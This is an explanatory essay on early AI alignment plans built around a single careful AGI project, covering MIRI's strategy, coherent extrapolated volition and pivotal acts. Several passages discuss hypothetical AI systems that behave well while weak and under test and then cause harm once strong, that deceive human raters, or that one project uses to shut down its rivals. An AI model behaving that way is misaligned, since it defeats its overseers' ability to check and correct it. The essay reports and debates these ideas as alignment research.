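# Early AI alignment plans built around one careful AGI project

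## Why early planners thought in terms of one project

Between about 2000 and 2021, a few researchers wrote plans for getting humanity safely through the arrival of artificial intelligence as capable as people. Most of the detailed plans relied on a single project to do the decisive work. It would be ahead of its rivals, hard to spy on, and run by patient people who cared more about caution than winning. Much of this thinking came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a California nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. DeepMind and OpenAI later tried to build parts of the idea into their organisations.

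Early planners thought in terms of one project because of what they believed about how AI would develop. Such a plan seems stranger when several large companies are openly pursuing AGI, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were by the time of *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of expert opinion.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than the former world champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else, whereas an AGI could learn chess, draft a contract and carry out AI research.

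Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Early writers called this goal "Friendly AI". If a company asks a system to raise profits and the system falsifies the accounts, it is capable but not aligned. Testing may not expose the problem. In a 2011 paper on AI arms races, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Stuart Armstrong noted that more resources and better defences help with almost any goal. They warned that a system with bad goals could therefore behave well while it was weak and under test, and do great harm once it was strong.

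Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or months. For example, a laboratory might have a human-level system in March, and by May nobody can follow what it is doing. A slow takeoff lasts years, which is long enough for elections to be held, treaties to be signed and competitors to emerge.

Lead time is how long the second-placed project would need to match what the first can do now. Shulman and Armstrong used the example of nuclear weapons. The first five countries to test one did so in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the American lead over the Soviet Union was four years. But Soviet spies had worked inside the Manhattan Project, and British scientists had taken part in it openly, so isolated rivals would probably have taken longer.

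The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A state would have one if its AI could disarm every nuclear-armed rival without retaliation.

If the holder uses such an advantage, the result may be a singleton, a world in which one decision-making body can prevent any challenge to its authority. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine as possible examples. A singleton could stop arms races and solve other problems that independent states may be unable to solve together. It could also go wrong, and no neighbour would be left to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanent.

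### A small field waiting for an idea

Before 2015 most AI research aimed at narrow systems, and few groups set out to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first to survey them in those terms. A 2020 follow-up, featured on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, covered 72 projects across 37 countries. That is more than a few, but the planners cared about the number of serious contenders to build AGI first. They also thought they might have a long time. According to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), many researchers had argued that AGI would come within the next twenty to one hundred years. On that schedule, the project that mattered might not exist yet, and somebody could still found it on the right principles.

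Many early planners expected AGI to come from a better idea more than from a bigger budget. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If an AI had to match the whole of humanity, it would need near 10²⁶ operations a second (seven billion people × 100 billion neurons each × 1,000 synapses per neuron × about 100 firings a second), far more than any project of the time could have bought.

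Yudkowsky thought this a wild overestimate of the competition. He argued that most people are not scientists, and that scientists spend decades in school, sleep, fill in forms, and share ideas through the narrow channel of speech, whereas an AI could copy a skill from one machine to the next. His example was a 1999 chess game that Kasparov played against the world over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part, with about five thousand voting on a typical move, and Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that Kasparov was reading the other side's discussion forum during the game, which weakens the example substantially. Given the limits on human scientists, he suspected that a "moderately well-funded project" could buy enough computing to compete with the effort civilisation really puts into a scientific problem.

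He admitted that much of this is amateur sociology of science. But if it is right, an algorithm rather than money separates the winner from the rest, and a small team can find one and keep it secret.

### From a week's lead to a permanent one

The expectation of a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to improve their own design. The improved machines would then find further improvements, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute's purpose was to prevent a catastrophe from such an explosion.

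To illustrate how fast events might move, Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from a laboratory by courier, and uses them to start building molecular machinery. The whole sequence takes about a week, or roughly 19,500 years of thinking for the AI. He did not claim that events would take this course.

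Fast progress alone does not guarantee a lasting lead, because others can copy discoveries. In 2013, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3, even though compounding knowledge should have favored the more advanced economy. China could easily import what others had already discovered. By contrast, the ancestors of humans left chimpanzees behind permanently because no useful genes crossed between the two lines. Yudkowsky used these cases to illustrate opposite extremes for AI.

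In the "extremely local" scenario, the few leading projects publish little, and their systems differ so much in design that an improvement to one is useless to another. One project then finds a basic algorithmic improvement that it shares with nobody, and its AI passes the point at which each gain in ability leads to more than one further gain, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Even a competitor that was only seven days behind is left far behind, and the leading AI can shut down or restrict any rival. In the "extremely global" scenario, there are many AIs, similar enough to trade improvements freely. Selling an innovation pays better than hiding it, projects that fall behind can catch up using cheap knowledge, and nobody ends up in charge.

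Yudkowsky leaned toward the local extreme, mainly because he expected each gain in intelligence to make the next so much easier that other factors would hardly matter. Shulman and Armstrong reached a similar view from military history. They argued that being one generation of weapons behind is seldom fatal, since older weapons still deter. But a rival only months behind at the start of an intelligence explosion could fall many generations behind before its own began.

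The economist Robin Hanson never accepted this. In a passage that Muehlhauser has reproduced, Hanson compared the local scenario to a super-villain comic book plot, in which a lone genius has a flash of insight and builds a genius AI in a hidden lair. He doubted that a few geniuses account for nearly as much progress as the scenario requires, and if many people contribute, a single project is unlikely to outpace all the others combined. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this had moved him "significantly" toward taking the distributed picture seriously. They disagreed about whether improvements would spread faster than the leader could compound them, and neither side had a way to measure this.

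A fast takeoff and a single winner are separate ideas, and people have since accepted one without the other. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress alone could plausibly produce faster and faster advances. But in Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), some versions of the explosion spread power among the owners of algorithms, the owners of chips and the countries that supply the semiconductor industry.

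### Why the answer was a project and not a treaty

Someone who believed in the local scenario could still have concluded that governments should stop the race. Shulman and Armstrong saw strong reasons for an agreement, but also stronger obstacles than nuclear arms control had faced. A bomb requires rare materials and large, recognisable plants, while AI research can proceed with skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to watch both throughout every member state. Sanctions might not work either, since a government that cheated successfully could by then be strong enough to ignore them.

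In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. He regarded those that require everyone as hopeless, because a single defector ruins them. Those that require a majority take decades of political work and a lot of luck. A local strategy requires only one concentrated effort, and raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than changing world politics. That can be enough if the outcome for life on Earth depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. One project then has to get alignment right once, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

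Early planners who held these premises could reasonably conclude that the first project would decide everything. With few contenders, a project that had an insight the others lacked could become the clear leader, and a fast takeoff would turn even a small lead into an overwhelming one. If a treaty wasn't achievable, planners could only try to influence who led and how carefully they worked.

### Six assumptions

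Turning that conclusion into a plan takes more than the premises about technology. Six assumptions recur, in different strengths, from one plan to the next:

1. One project has a long lead. Seven days may be enough to win, but careful work uses up time. Yudkowsky expected a project that checked each of its AI's self-modifications to carry "a significant handicap" against less restrained competitors.
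2. The project can keep its work secret and secure. A stolen insight ends the lead, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 was the obvious precedent.
3. Its leaders stay cautious under pressure. Shulman and Armstrong feared a selection effect, in which those with the rosiest estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, would tend to take the lead.
4. There is time to solve alignment first, before anyone can build an AGI without it.
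5. A limited system can do enough to make the world safe, so that the project need not hand everything to an unlimited one. An early form of the thought is the suggestion by Shulman and Armstrong that whoever gained a decisive advantage from early AI systems might use them to enforce safety rules and "go slow" afterwards.
6. Governments and rivals tolerate the result. Bostrom warned of the costs and risks if one group tried to create a singleton by force while others still had significant power.

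A plan can rest on any of these as a forecast, a condition or an aim, and readers of the early literature often confuse the three. A forecast is a statement that something will happen, such as Yudkowsky's expectation of a local takeoff. A condition is something that success requires, whether or not it is likely. For example, Shulman and Armstrong wrote that it "seems very probable" that humanity could avoid the risks of advanced AI, given abundant time and centralised, careful effort, but they added that an arms race might not permit such caution. An aim is something the planners mean to bring about themselves. Yudkowsky thought that even in a world tending toward many competing AIs, it might be feasible to give a "nice" project enough money, computers and talented researchers to pull ahead of the others and become a singleton.

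An author can treat a long lead for one project as a prediction, a requirement for safety, or a goal. If no project gains such a lead, the prediction was wrong and the goal was not met, but safety may still have required that lead.

How much a plan depends on an assumption is a separate question, which a method from military planning can help answer. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), written at the RAND Corporation for the US Army, calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. A slightly stricter test suits plans whose goal is survival. Under this test, an assumption is essential if the plan, otherwise unchanged, would not reach its own goal without it.

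Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. If the goal is a romantic evening, the couple can still have one indoors in bad weather, but the plan fails if the guest doesn't come. Dewar separated how much a plan depends on an assumption from how likely that assumption is to hold. The dinner depends on the guest as much on a spouse's birthday as on a first date, but the spouse is much more likely to come.

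## From building Friendly AI to a limited first AGI: the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2000–2023

The Singularity Institute first planned to build the AI itself, the most direct version of a one-project plan. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

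At first the founders wanted this to happen as fast as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. According to MIRI's 2024 account of its history, the founders trusted it to decide well because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

Yudkowsky dropped that assumption after looking closely at the problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was already working out what design features a benevolent AI would need, and by about 2003 the Institute had made alignment its main concern. He later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he took no comfort in never having had code ready to run, because he had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and pull the trigger. The Institute still meant to build the AI, but someone now had to work out what goals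 it should have.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) gave his answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, usually shortened to CEV. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the central idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks you for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, while giving him box B would respect his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew what you know.

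CEV does the same for humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, could weigh every argument, understood themselves perfectly and had more self-control. It then acts on whatever most of these idealised people would agree on. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly all of them might still not want to be turned into paperclips.

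The proposal would let a small team start a very powerful AI without writing its own values into it. In a June 2004 email, Yudkowsky described switching the AI on as an act of humanity's collective volition, which could then decide to rewrite the AI or replace it. But the builders would still choose whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them. Nobody could check the result, since it depends on what billions of people would think in conditions no one has experienced. Arbital describes CEV as a goal only for developers who are extremely confident they can align an AGI on complicated targets.

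Yudkowsky treated the details as provisional. He joked in the 2004 paper that it should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but the insight came after two days.

In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky distinguished two ways for a Friendly AI project to fail. In a technical failure, the builders misunderstand their own code, and the AI does something they didn't intend. In a philosophical failure, the code works as intended, but the builders chose the wrong goal. CEV guards against philosophical failure because the builders don't need to know the right answer in advance. It probably makes technical failure more likely, because such an intricate goal is harder to implement correctly.

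He also considered making people smarter first and leaving AI to them. He wrote that he did not "assign strong confidence" to the view that Friendly AI was easier or safer than human augmentation, and that he might switch jobs if a better technique appeared.

### Could one small team outrun the world?

All this assumed that a small team could build AGI before everyone else. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about that for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book.

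Hanson's best argument came from economic history. Humans, farming and industry had each greatly increased the rate of growth when they arrived, but Britain, which industrialised first, could not keep the gains to itself because other countries copied it. Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required a single project to double its capability about sixty times in roughly a week, or about once every three hours, and he knew of no precedent close to that.

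Hanson cited a team that had tried to improve its own ability to improve. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make his group better at building tools. The tools were good and other people adopted them, but the group never got far ahead of the rest of the computer industry. Hanson also thought that a capable mind consists mostly of a huge stock of knowledge and skills, which many firms would build and trade.

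Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had sped up only the work outside the researchers' heads, while the brains that had the ideas stayed the same. This is also true of Hanson's historical cases, in which human brains of roughly constant design made nearly all the improvements. An AI that rewrites itself changes the system making the improvements, so past growth rates may be of little use in predicting how fast it would improve.

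This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's trend lines, but it doesn't provide an estimate to replace them. Even if history doesn't limit how fast AI can advance, that wouldn't mean one team will gain a decisive lead in a week.

Hanson also raised the problem of how the winning project would treat the losers, which he separated from whether an AI obeys its makers. If everyone believes that the winner takes all, each project has a reason to race and to fear the others. Hanson suggested that rival projects could own shares in one another, so that each would gain from the others' success.

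Later evidence partly supported each of them. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) noted that fairly general algorithms had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest within months, without a major conceptual advance. That supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI can pass human ability abruptly. But the algorithms also needed what MIRI called "copious compute", which suits a rich company better than a small team with a secret.

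### Building safety in from the start

In October 2013 Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder, and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later chief executive of Anthropic). According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he still described the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem. He added that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement". Another project could do it, he said, if it was far more concerned with safety than any existing project and had worked that way from the beginning.

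He doubted that handing a careless project a set of safety results at the last minute would rescue it. He argued that developers who begin with a safe overall design can be relaxed about many of the parts, and could, for instance, use a well-understood statistical vision system in a Friendly AI. But if they build a powerful system first, they probably cannot add a safe design afterwards.

Steinhardt thought this too absolute. In his view, the more technical safety research people had done, the later in development they could apply it. Amodei doubted that a system would necessarily be dangerous just because it contained modules whose inner workings nobody understood, since the system itself might understand their limits. They were arguing about how much of the AI field's work a cautious project could use. If Yudkowsky was right, such a project would have to give up many of the fastest methods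 and would need a longer lead to make up for it.

Over the next few years MIRI also came to favour building a limited system that would do particular scientific and engineering jobs for its operators. The original Friendly AI would have been a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own to bring about a good future. A participant in a later online discussion tentatively dated the switch to about 2016.

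### The eight links

In December 2017, in the middle of a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) published a short account of its thinking under the heading "Strategic background". The method was to start with a good outcome, ask how it would most likely come about, and then ask the same question about the answer, until the reasoning reached something people could do now. This gave eight links:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about. People know very little about this yet, so anyone who rushes to lock in one vision will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
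2. To avoid that rush, humanity has a stable period in which to improve its judgement and solve alignment in full, including for AGI that acts on its own.
3. Before the stable period can begin, somebody ends the acute risk period, the time during which some project could build a catastrophic AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under that kind of pressure to turn out very badly.
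4. To end the danger, people use some new technology. MIRI thought that several future technologies might be enough.
5. A project develops the technology with task-directed AGI, which carries out limited tasks set by its operators. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other means of ending the danger.
6. For that purpose, developers build a minimal aligned AGI, which is an aligned AGI with only the capabilities the job requires.
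7. Two things make the sixth link possible. (a) An operationally adequate project, MIRI's term for one that meets minimum standards of command, secrecy, security, motive, alignment skill and resources, has a technological lead. (b) Its developers understand in detail how their system works.
8. Leading researchers steer the field toward kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align, so that such a system is available to build.

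The order is very different from the original plan, in which a sovereign pursuing CEV would have gone more or less straight to the first link. In a 2022 comment on *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI put CEV, or something like it, in the first two links, after the immediate danger had passed. The first AGI would only have to buy time, through what MIRI called a pivotal act.

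MIRI also no longer assumed that the project would be small. It thought anything from a Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration might build AGI, depending on how much money it took and how mature the field was by then.

### Why minimal?

MIRI expected alignment to be very hard and each extra capability to make it harder. For example, an AGI that designs laboratory equipment has to know a lot of physics and engineering, but it may not need to predict how its operators will react to what it tells them. If the operators can leave that ability out, they have one less thing to align and the system has one less way to deceive them.

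The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy doubted that a limited task was the easier target. A standard example of such a task is putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. She argued that "undesirable" is a very complex concept, while what an agent wants may be a more natural one, with a relatively short mathematical description. An AI that works out people's wishes and follows them might therefore be easier to build.

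Yudkowsky replied that CEV would be unnecessary if humans had a known utility function, meaning an exact ranking of outcomes. As things stand, developers would have to train a dangerously intelligent system using only data gathered while it was weak, and a smarter system can fool human raters. He thought corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, would be much easier to train into a system than CEV. Kosoy's objection does identify a real problem, though, because limiting an AGI to one task helps only if the developers can say precisely what counts as staying within it.

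### Why a lead, and why understanding?

In the 2008 debate, a small lead mattered because it might grow into an overwhelming one. In the first half of link seven, from 2017, MIRI instead wanted a lead large enough for the project to "spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures".

The second half would require developers to know what problem each part of the system was solving, how it solved it, and how the parts fitted together. MIRI compared this with secure software, which engineers build so that a security professional can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. The AGI developers would have to state and check every basic assumption behind their safety case. They could change the system only in ways that still let them explain simply why it had no unforeseen weaknesses.

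For example, a project might find that its engineering AGI solves problems twice as fast after a round of training, and nobody can work out why. Under MIRI's standard, the project could not keep the improvement, but a less careful rival could, which is another reason the careful project needs a lead.

The eighth link affects how long that lead has to be. MIRI thought most approaches to AGI could not be aligned afterwards without "long, multi-year delays", so a project using one of them would need to be years ahead. A project with a more understandable design could manage with a shorter lead.

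MIRI's own forecasts made this link look harder to achieve. Earlier that year, MIRI had said in its strategy update that it now expected AGI sooner than before, though it still put medium-to-high probability on there being none by 2035. If AGI came soon, MIRI reasoned, it would probably resemble existing machine learning systems. Those systems learn their own internal methods from data, and their developers generally cannot explain those methods in the detail MIRI wanted.

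### Two misreadings

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger corrected readers who had taken the eight links for MIRI's work plan. He wrote that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI, and that the list described what it would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes." MIRI directed its own research at the eighth link, hoping to clear up confusions about reasoning and decision-making and pass what it learned to the leading developers.

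MIRI's claim was conditional, so it could regard an adequate project with a long lead as the most likely route to survival and still think survival unlikely. Similarly, if somebody survives a fall from an aircraft without a parachute, deep snow may be the most likely explanation, but that is no reason to expect snow. MIRI said in the fundraising post that no project meeting all its conditions existed. It also thought that other, less probable routes deserved some of the world's resources.

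Others misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was recommending the least possible safety work followed by immediate deployment. Bensinger explained that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it as few capabilities as possible. He said the system should still fail safely if it turned out much smarter than they had intended. He thought a project was in serious trouble if it relied on limited hardware to keep its AGI from finding harmful plans, and he wanted a system that would not search for them at all.

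Issa Rice, who compiles histories of AI safety organisations, asked when MIRI would publish the further explanation it had promised. Bensinger replied that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to write about them in a way it was happy to publish. Rice then asked why MIRI kept adding stages to its plan. It had first planned to build a sovereign, then to build a task-directed AGI before the sovereign, and now it seemed to be adding a minimal aligned AGI before that. Rice was not sure whether this was a third stage or a new name for the second, and did not think MIRI had ever explained the original change.

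### From research to a halt

MIRI's budget in 2017 was about $1.9 million. That year it began more engineering-heavy research projects and kept the exploratory work private, partly to avoid helping others reach AGI sooner. It also continued its older mathematical research, where progress had been uneven. Nate Soares, then its executive director, rated each area from 1 for limited progress to 5 for sizable progress. Work on how to reason about unproven mathematical facts scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Value specification, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals, scored 1 in 2015 and 2 in 2016. Error tolerance, or keeping a system safe when its designers have made mistakes, scored 1 in both years.

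In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They had no replacement ready. Bensinger explained this more fully in 2022, but warned that neither man had reviewed his explanation. He said that the research had produced some results, but that MIRI's leaders thought AGI was coming too soon for work at that pace to matter. Some researchers continued the old programmes while Soares and Yudkowsky looked for something better.

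The assumption about time failed first. MIRI had concluded that nobody was on course to know how to align an AGI by the time somebody built one, not that alignment was impossible or that a careful project with a lead would be useless. But without knowing how to align an AGI, a project has no safe way to use its lead.

In 2023 MIRI turned to politics. Its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. This was nearly a reversal, since in 2008 Yudkowsky had thought strategies that needed everyone's cooperation were hopeless. MIRI acknowledged that it had long had more hope in a technical solution because a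 halt was obviously hard to negotiate and enforce.

MIRI had changed its mind because it had lost more of its hope in technical work and because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. Meanwhile, politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests to estimate the chance of a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought the new policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it knew of no plan with better odds.

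Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed about the balance. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical work on safety standards would persuade regulators and AI companies more effectively than philosophical arguments aimed at the public would.

In a comment quoted under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Yudkowsky said he no longer believed that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions cannot distinguish real alignment research from bogus research. He thought people would have to make themselves more intelligent first. On this view, even a project with a lead of several decades would not be enough.

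At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In late 2025, MIRI was still working for an international ban.

### Was the race a mistake from the start?

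MIRI gave up its plan because alignment proved too hard in the time available. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, thought MIRI should have rejected the plan even without that evidence. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he argued that the Friendly AI plan, as it stood around 2013, would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy.

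He objected first that MIRI would have been relying on its own untested answers to disputed questions in philosophy. He also argued that a small team could not find every hidden flaw in its design, or know that it had. A sufficiently cautious team would therefore never switch the AI on, which made the plan pointless, and switching it on anyway would be reckless. The plan would also have put enormous power in the hands of a few people at some stage, and most of the world, if told, would not have trusted them with it. Finally, he thought the plan had predictably encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and had drawn attention and money away from anyone calling for a pause.

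Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took the other side, though he described his reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He accepted most of the list but thought nearly everything on it was unavoidable. He argued that somebody was going to build very powerful AI, and that a large international laboratory would also rely on doubtful philosophy, miss hidden flaws and give key staff a chance to seize power. He did not expect such a laboratory to do better than the MIRI of 2010. He had understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but "every other possible plan is even worse", in which case listing its faults would not be enough to reject it.

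Byrnes also separated MIRI's plan to build an AI from its public warnings about AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard of the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Neither event required MIRI to be building an AI. Byrnes guessed that Demis Hassabis, another of the founders, had seen MIRI as a safety group that would never produce powerful AI, rather than as a rival. The charge that the plan itself started the race therefore has weaker support than the others.

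The discussion then turned to whether MIRI had ever meant to carry out the plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. As he remembered it, they were always trying to make technical progress, build up a field and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. Another participant pointed to a video, online by 2011, in which Yudkowsky gave the Institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Dai changed his description of the plan from taking over the world to building a "world-altering" AI. The early intention is well documented, but how long it lasted is much less clear, partly because MIRI kept much of its later research private.

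In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one commenter held that a team should go ahead if it truly had a solution, had checked it repeatedly, and had used a fair process to decide how to govern its use. Dai replied that cryptographers have published security proofs for widely used systems, with the whole field free to look for errors, and some of those systems still turned out to be insecure years later because an assumption in the proof was wrong. Dai argued that a small team working fast and in secret would have a harder problem and far fewer critics. The commenter thought this argument went too far, since experts do manage to build systems that are probably secure.

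Dai's point is strongest as an argument against secrecy. The early planners wanted a closed project so that nobody could steal its lead, but closing it would also keep out the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

There is some evidence that a small team can stop its own project. In the early 2010s Carl Shulman defended the idea of a small team partly by arguing that careful people could abandon a design they could not show to be safe. Habryka thought that MIRI had done roughly this when it gave up its research programme. But this was an easier test than the one Dai had in mind, because MIRI never had a nearly finished AGI that it was tempted to switch on.

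Dai proposed instead slowing AI down until more exceptionally intelligent people, produced through embryo selection or cloning, were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes was unconvinced. He said that existing geniuses had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, and that a world with more of them would probably reach the same outcome sooner.

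## The pivotal act: using the first AGI to end the danger from the next

MIRI's plan for a limited first AGI works only if some pivotal act would stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AGI, and if developers can align a system capable of performing that act.

### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act* entry defines pivotal acts as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" at first covered disasters too, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

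The entry dates from 2015, but the term spread only around 2021, when MIRI published a set of conversations about strategy. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) suggests that most people picked up the term from context, and that some used it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

Arbital had expected this and called the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. Making smarter-than-human AI safe is very hard, but an applicant knows how to finish a paper on unemployed truck drivers. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but unemployment is only one of many influences on how countries get along. Arbital treats as suspect any argument that relies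 on one influence among so many.

It is harder to find a pivotal act for an AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only prove theorems. The operators choose a theorem in advance, a program checks the AI's proof, and the operators throw the proof away so that the AI can't use it to influence anyone. They learn only that the theorem is provable. This might be quite safe, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. According to Arbital, MIRI would make the device a research priority if somebody found such a theorem.

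Arbital counts uploading researchers as a pivotal act. An AGI that is not allowed to model human minds in any detail would build equipment to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would get about 27 years of work done each day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but nobody else would have uploads, and researchers who had been racing the rest of the world would have practically unlimited time to check their work.

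Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and dealing any number of them leaves the aces in the deck. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal.

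Arbital gives no threshold between one percentage point and eighty. It lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as borderline. It also acknowledges that nobody would need to argue about categories if they could put solid numbers on what each action achieves. Without those numbers, people who share the definition can still disagree about most real proposals.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

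Arbital lists curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis as events that would not be pivotal. The last of these has now happened. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the hypothesis, which concerns how often prime numbers occur and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

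The classification holds so far, but only two weeks have passed and the definition concerns effects over a billion years. The proof stopped no AI project and did not solve alignment. It resembles the output of Arbital's sealed theorem-prover, except that Alpöge published it, so mathematicians can learn from its methods. What they learn still goes into mathematics as a whole, one of the large pools Arbital warned about.

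The system that found the proof alarmed people more than the theorem did. In July, forecasters had still expected the problem to last into the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. His reaction is consistent with Arbital's list, because an achievement that isn't pivotal can still be a sign that pivotal ones are close. But Williams thought this kind of ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

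Snider (2026) was more hopeful in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. Snider argued that AI had become superhuman at research before it could act broadly in the world, so people might be able to automate alignment research while it was still safe to do so. If that worked, it would be a version of the fifty uploads. A commenter replied that there might be no robust form of alignment to find, and that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would also greatly help anyone trying to build self-improving AI.

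The commenter's second point matters more for deciding what is pivotal. The fifty uploads change the odds because only one project has them. If every laboratory can buy the same research assistant and use it for any purpose, the race continues and may go faster.

### Five premises

The case for using the first AGI to stop the others needs five premises:

1. Soon after one project can build AGI, others will be able to, and one of them will build an unsafe one.
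2. Persuasion and law will not stop them in time.
3. A limited AGI could stop them, and nothing weaker could.
4. A limited AGI is easier to align than an unrestricted one.
5. Its operators would use it well and then stop.

### Rivals will soon build an unsafe AGI

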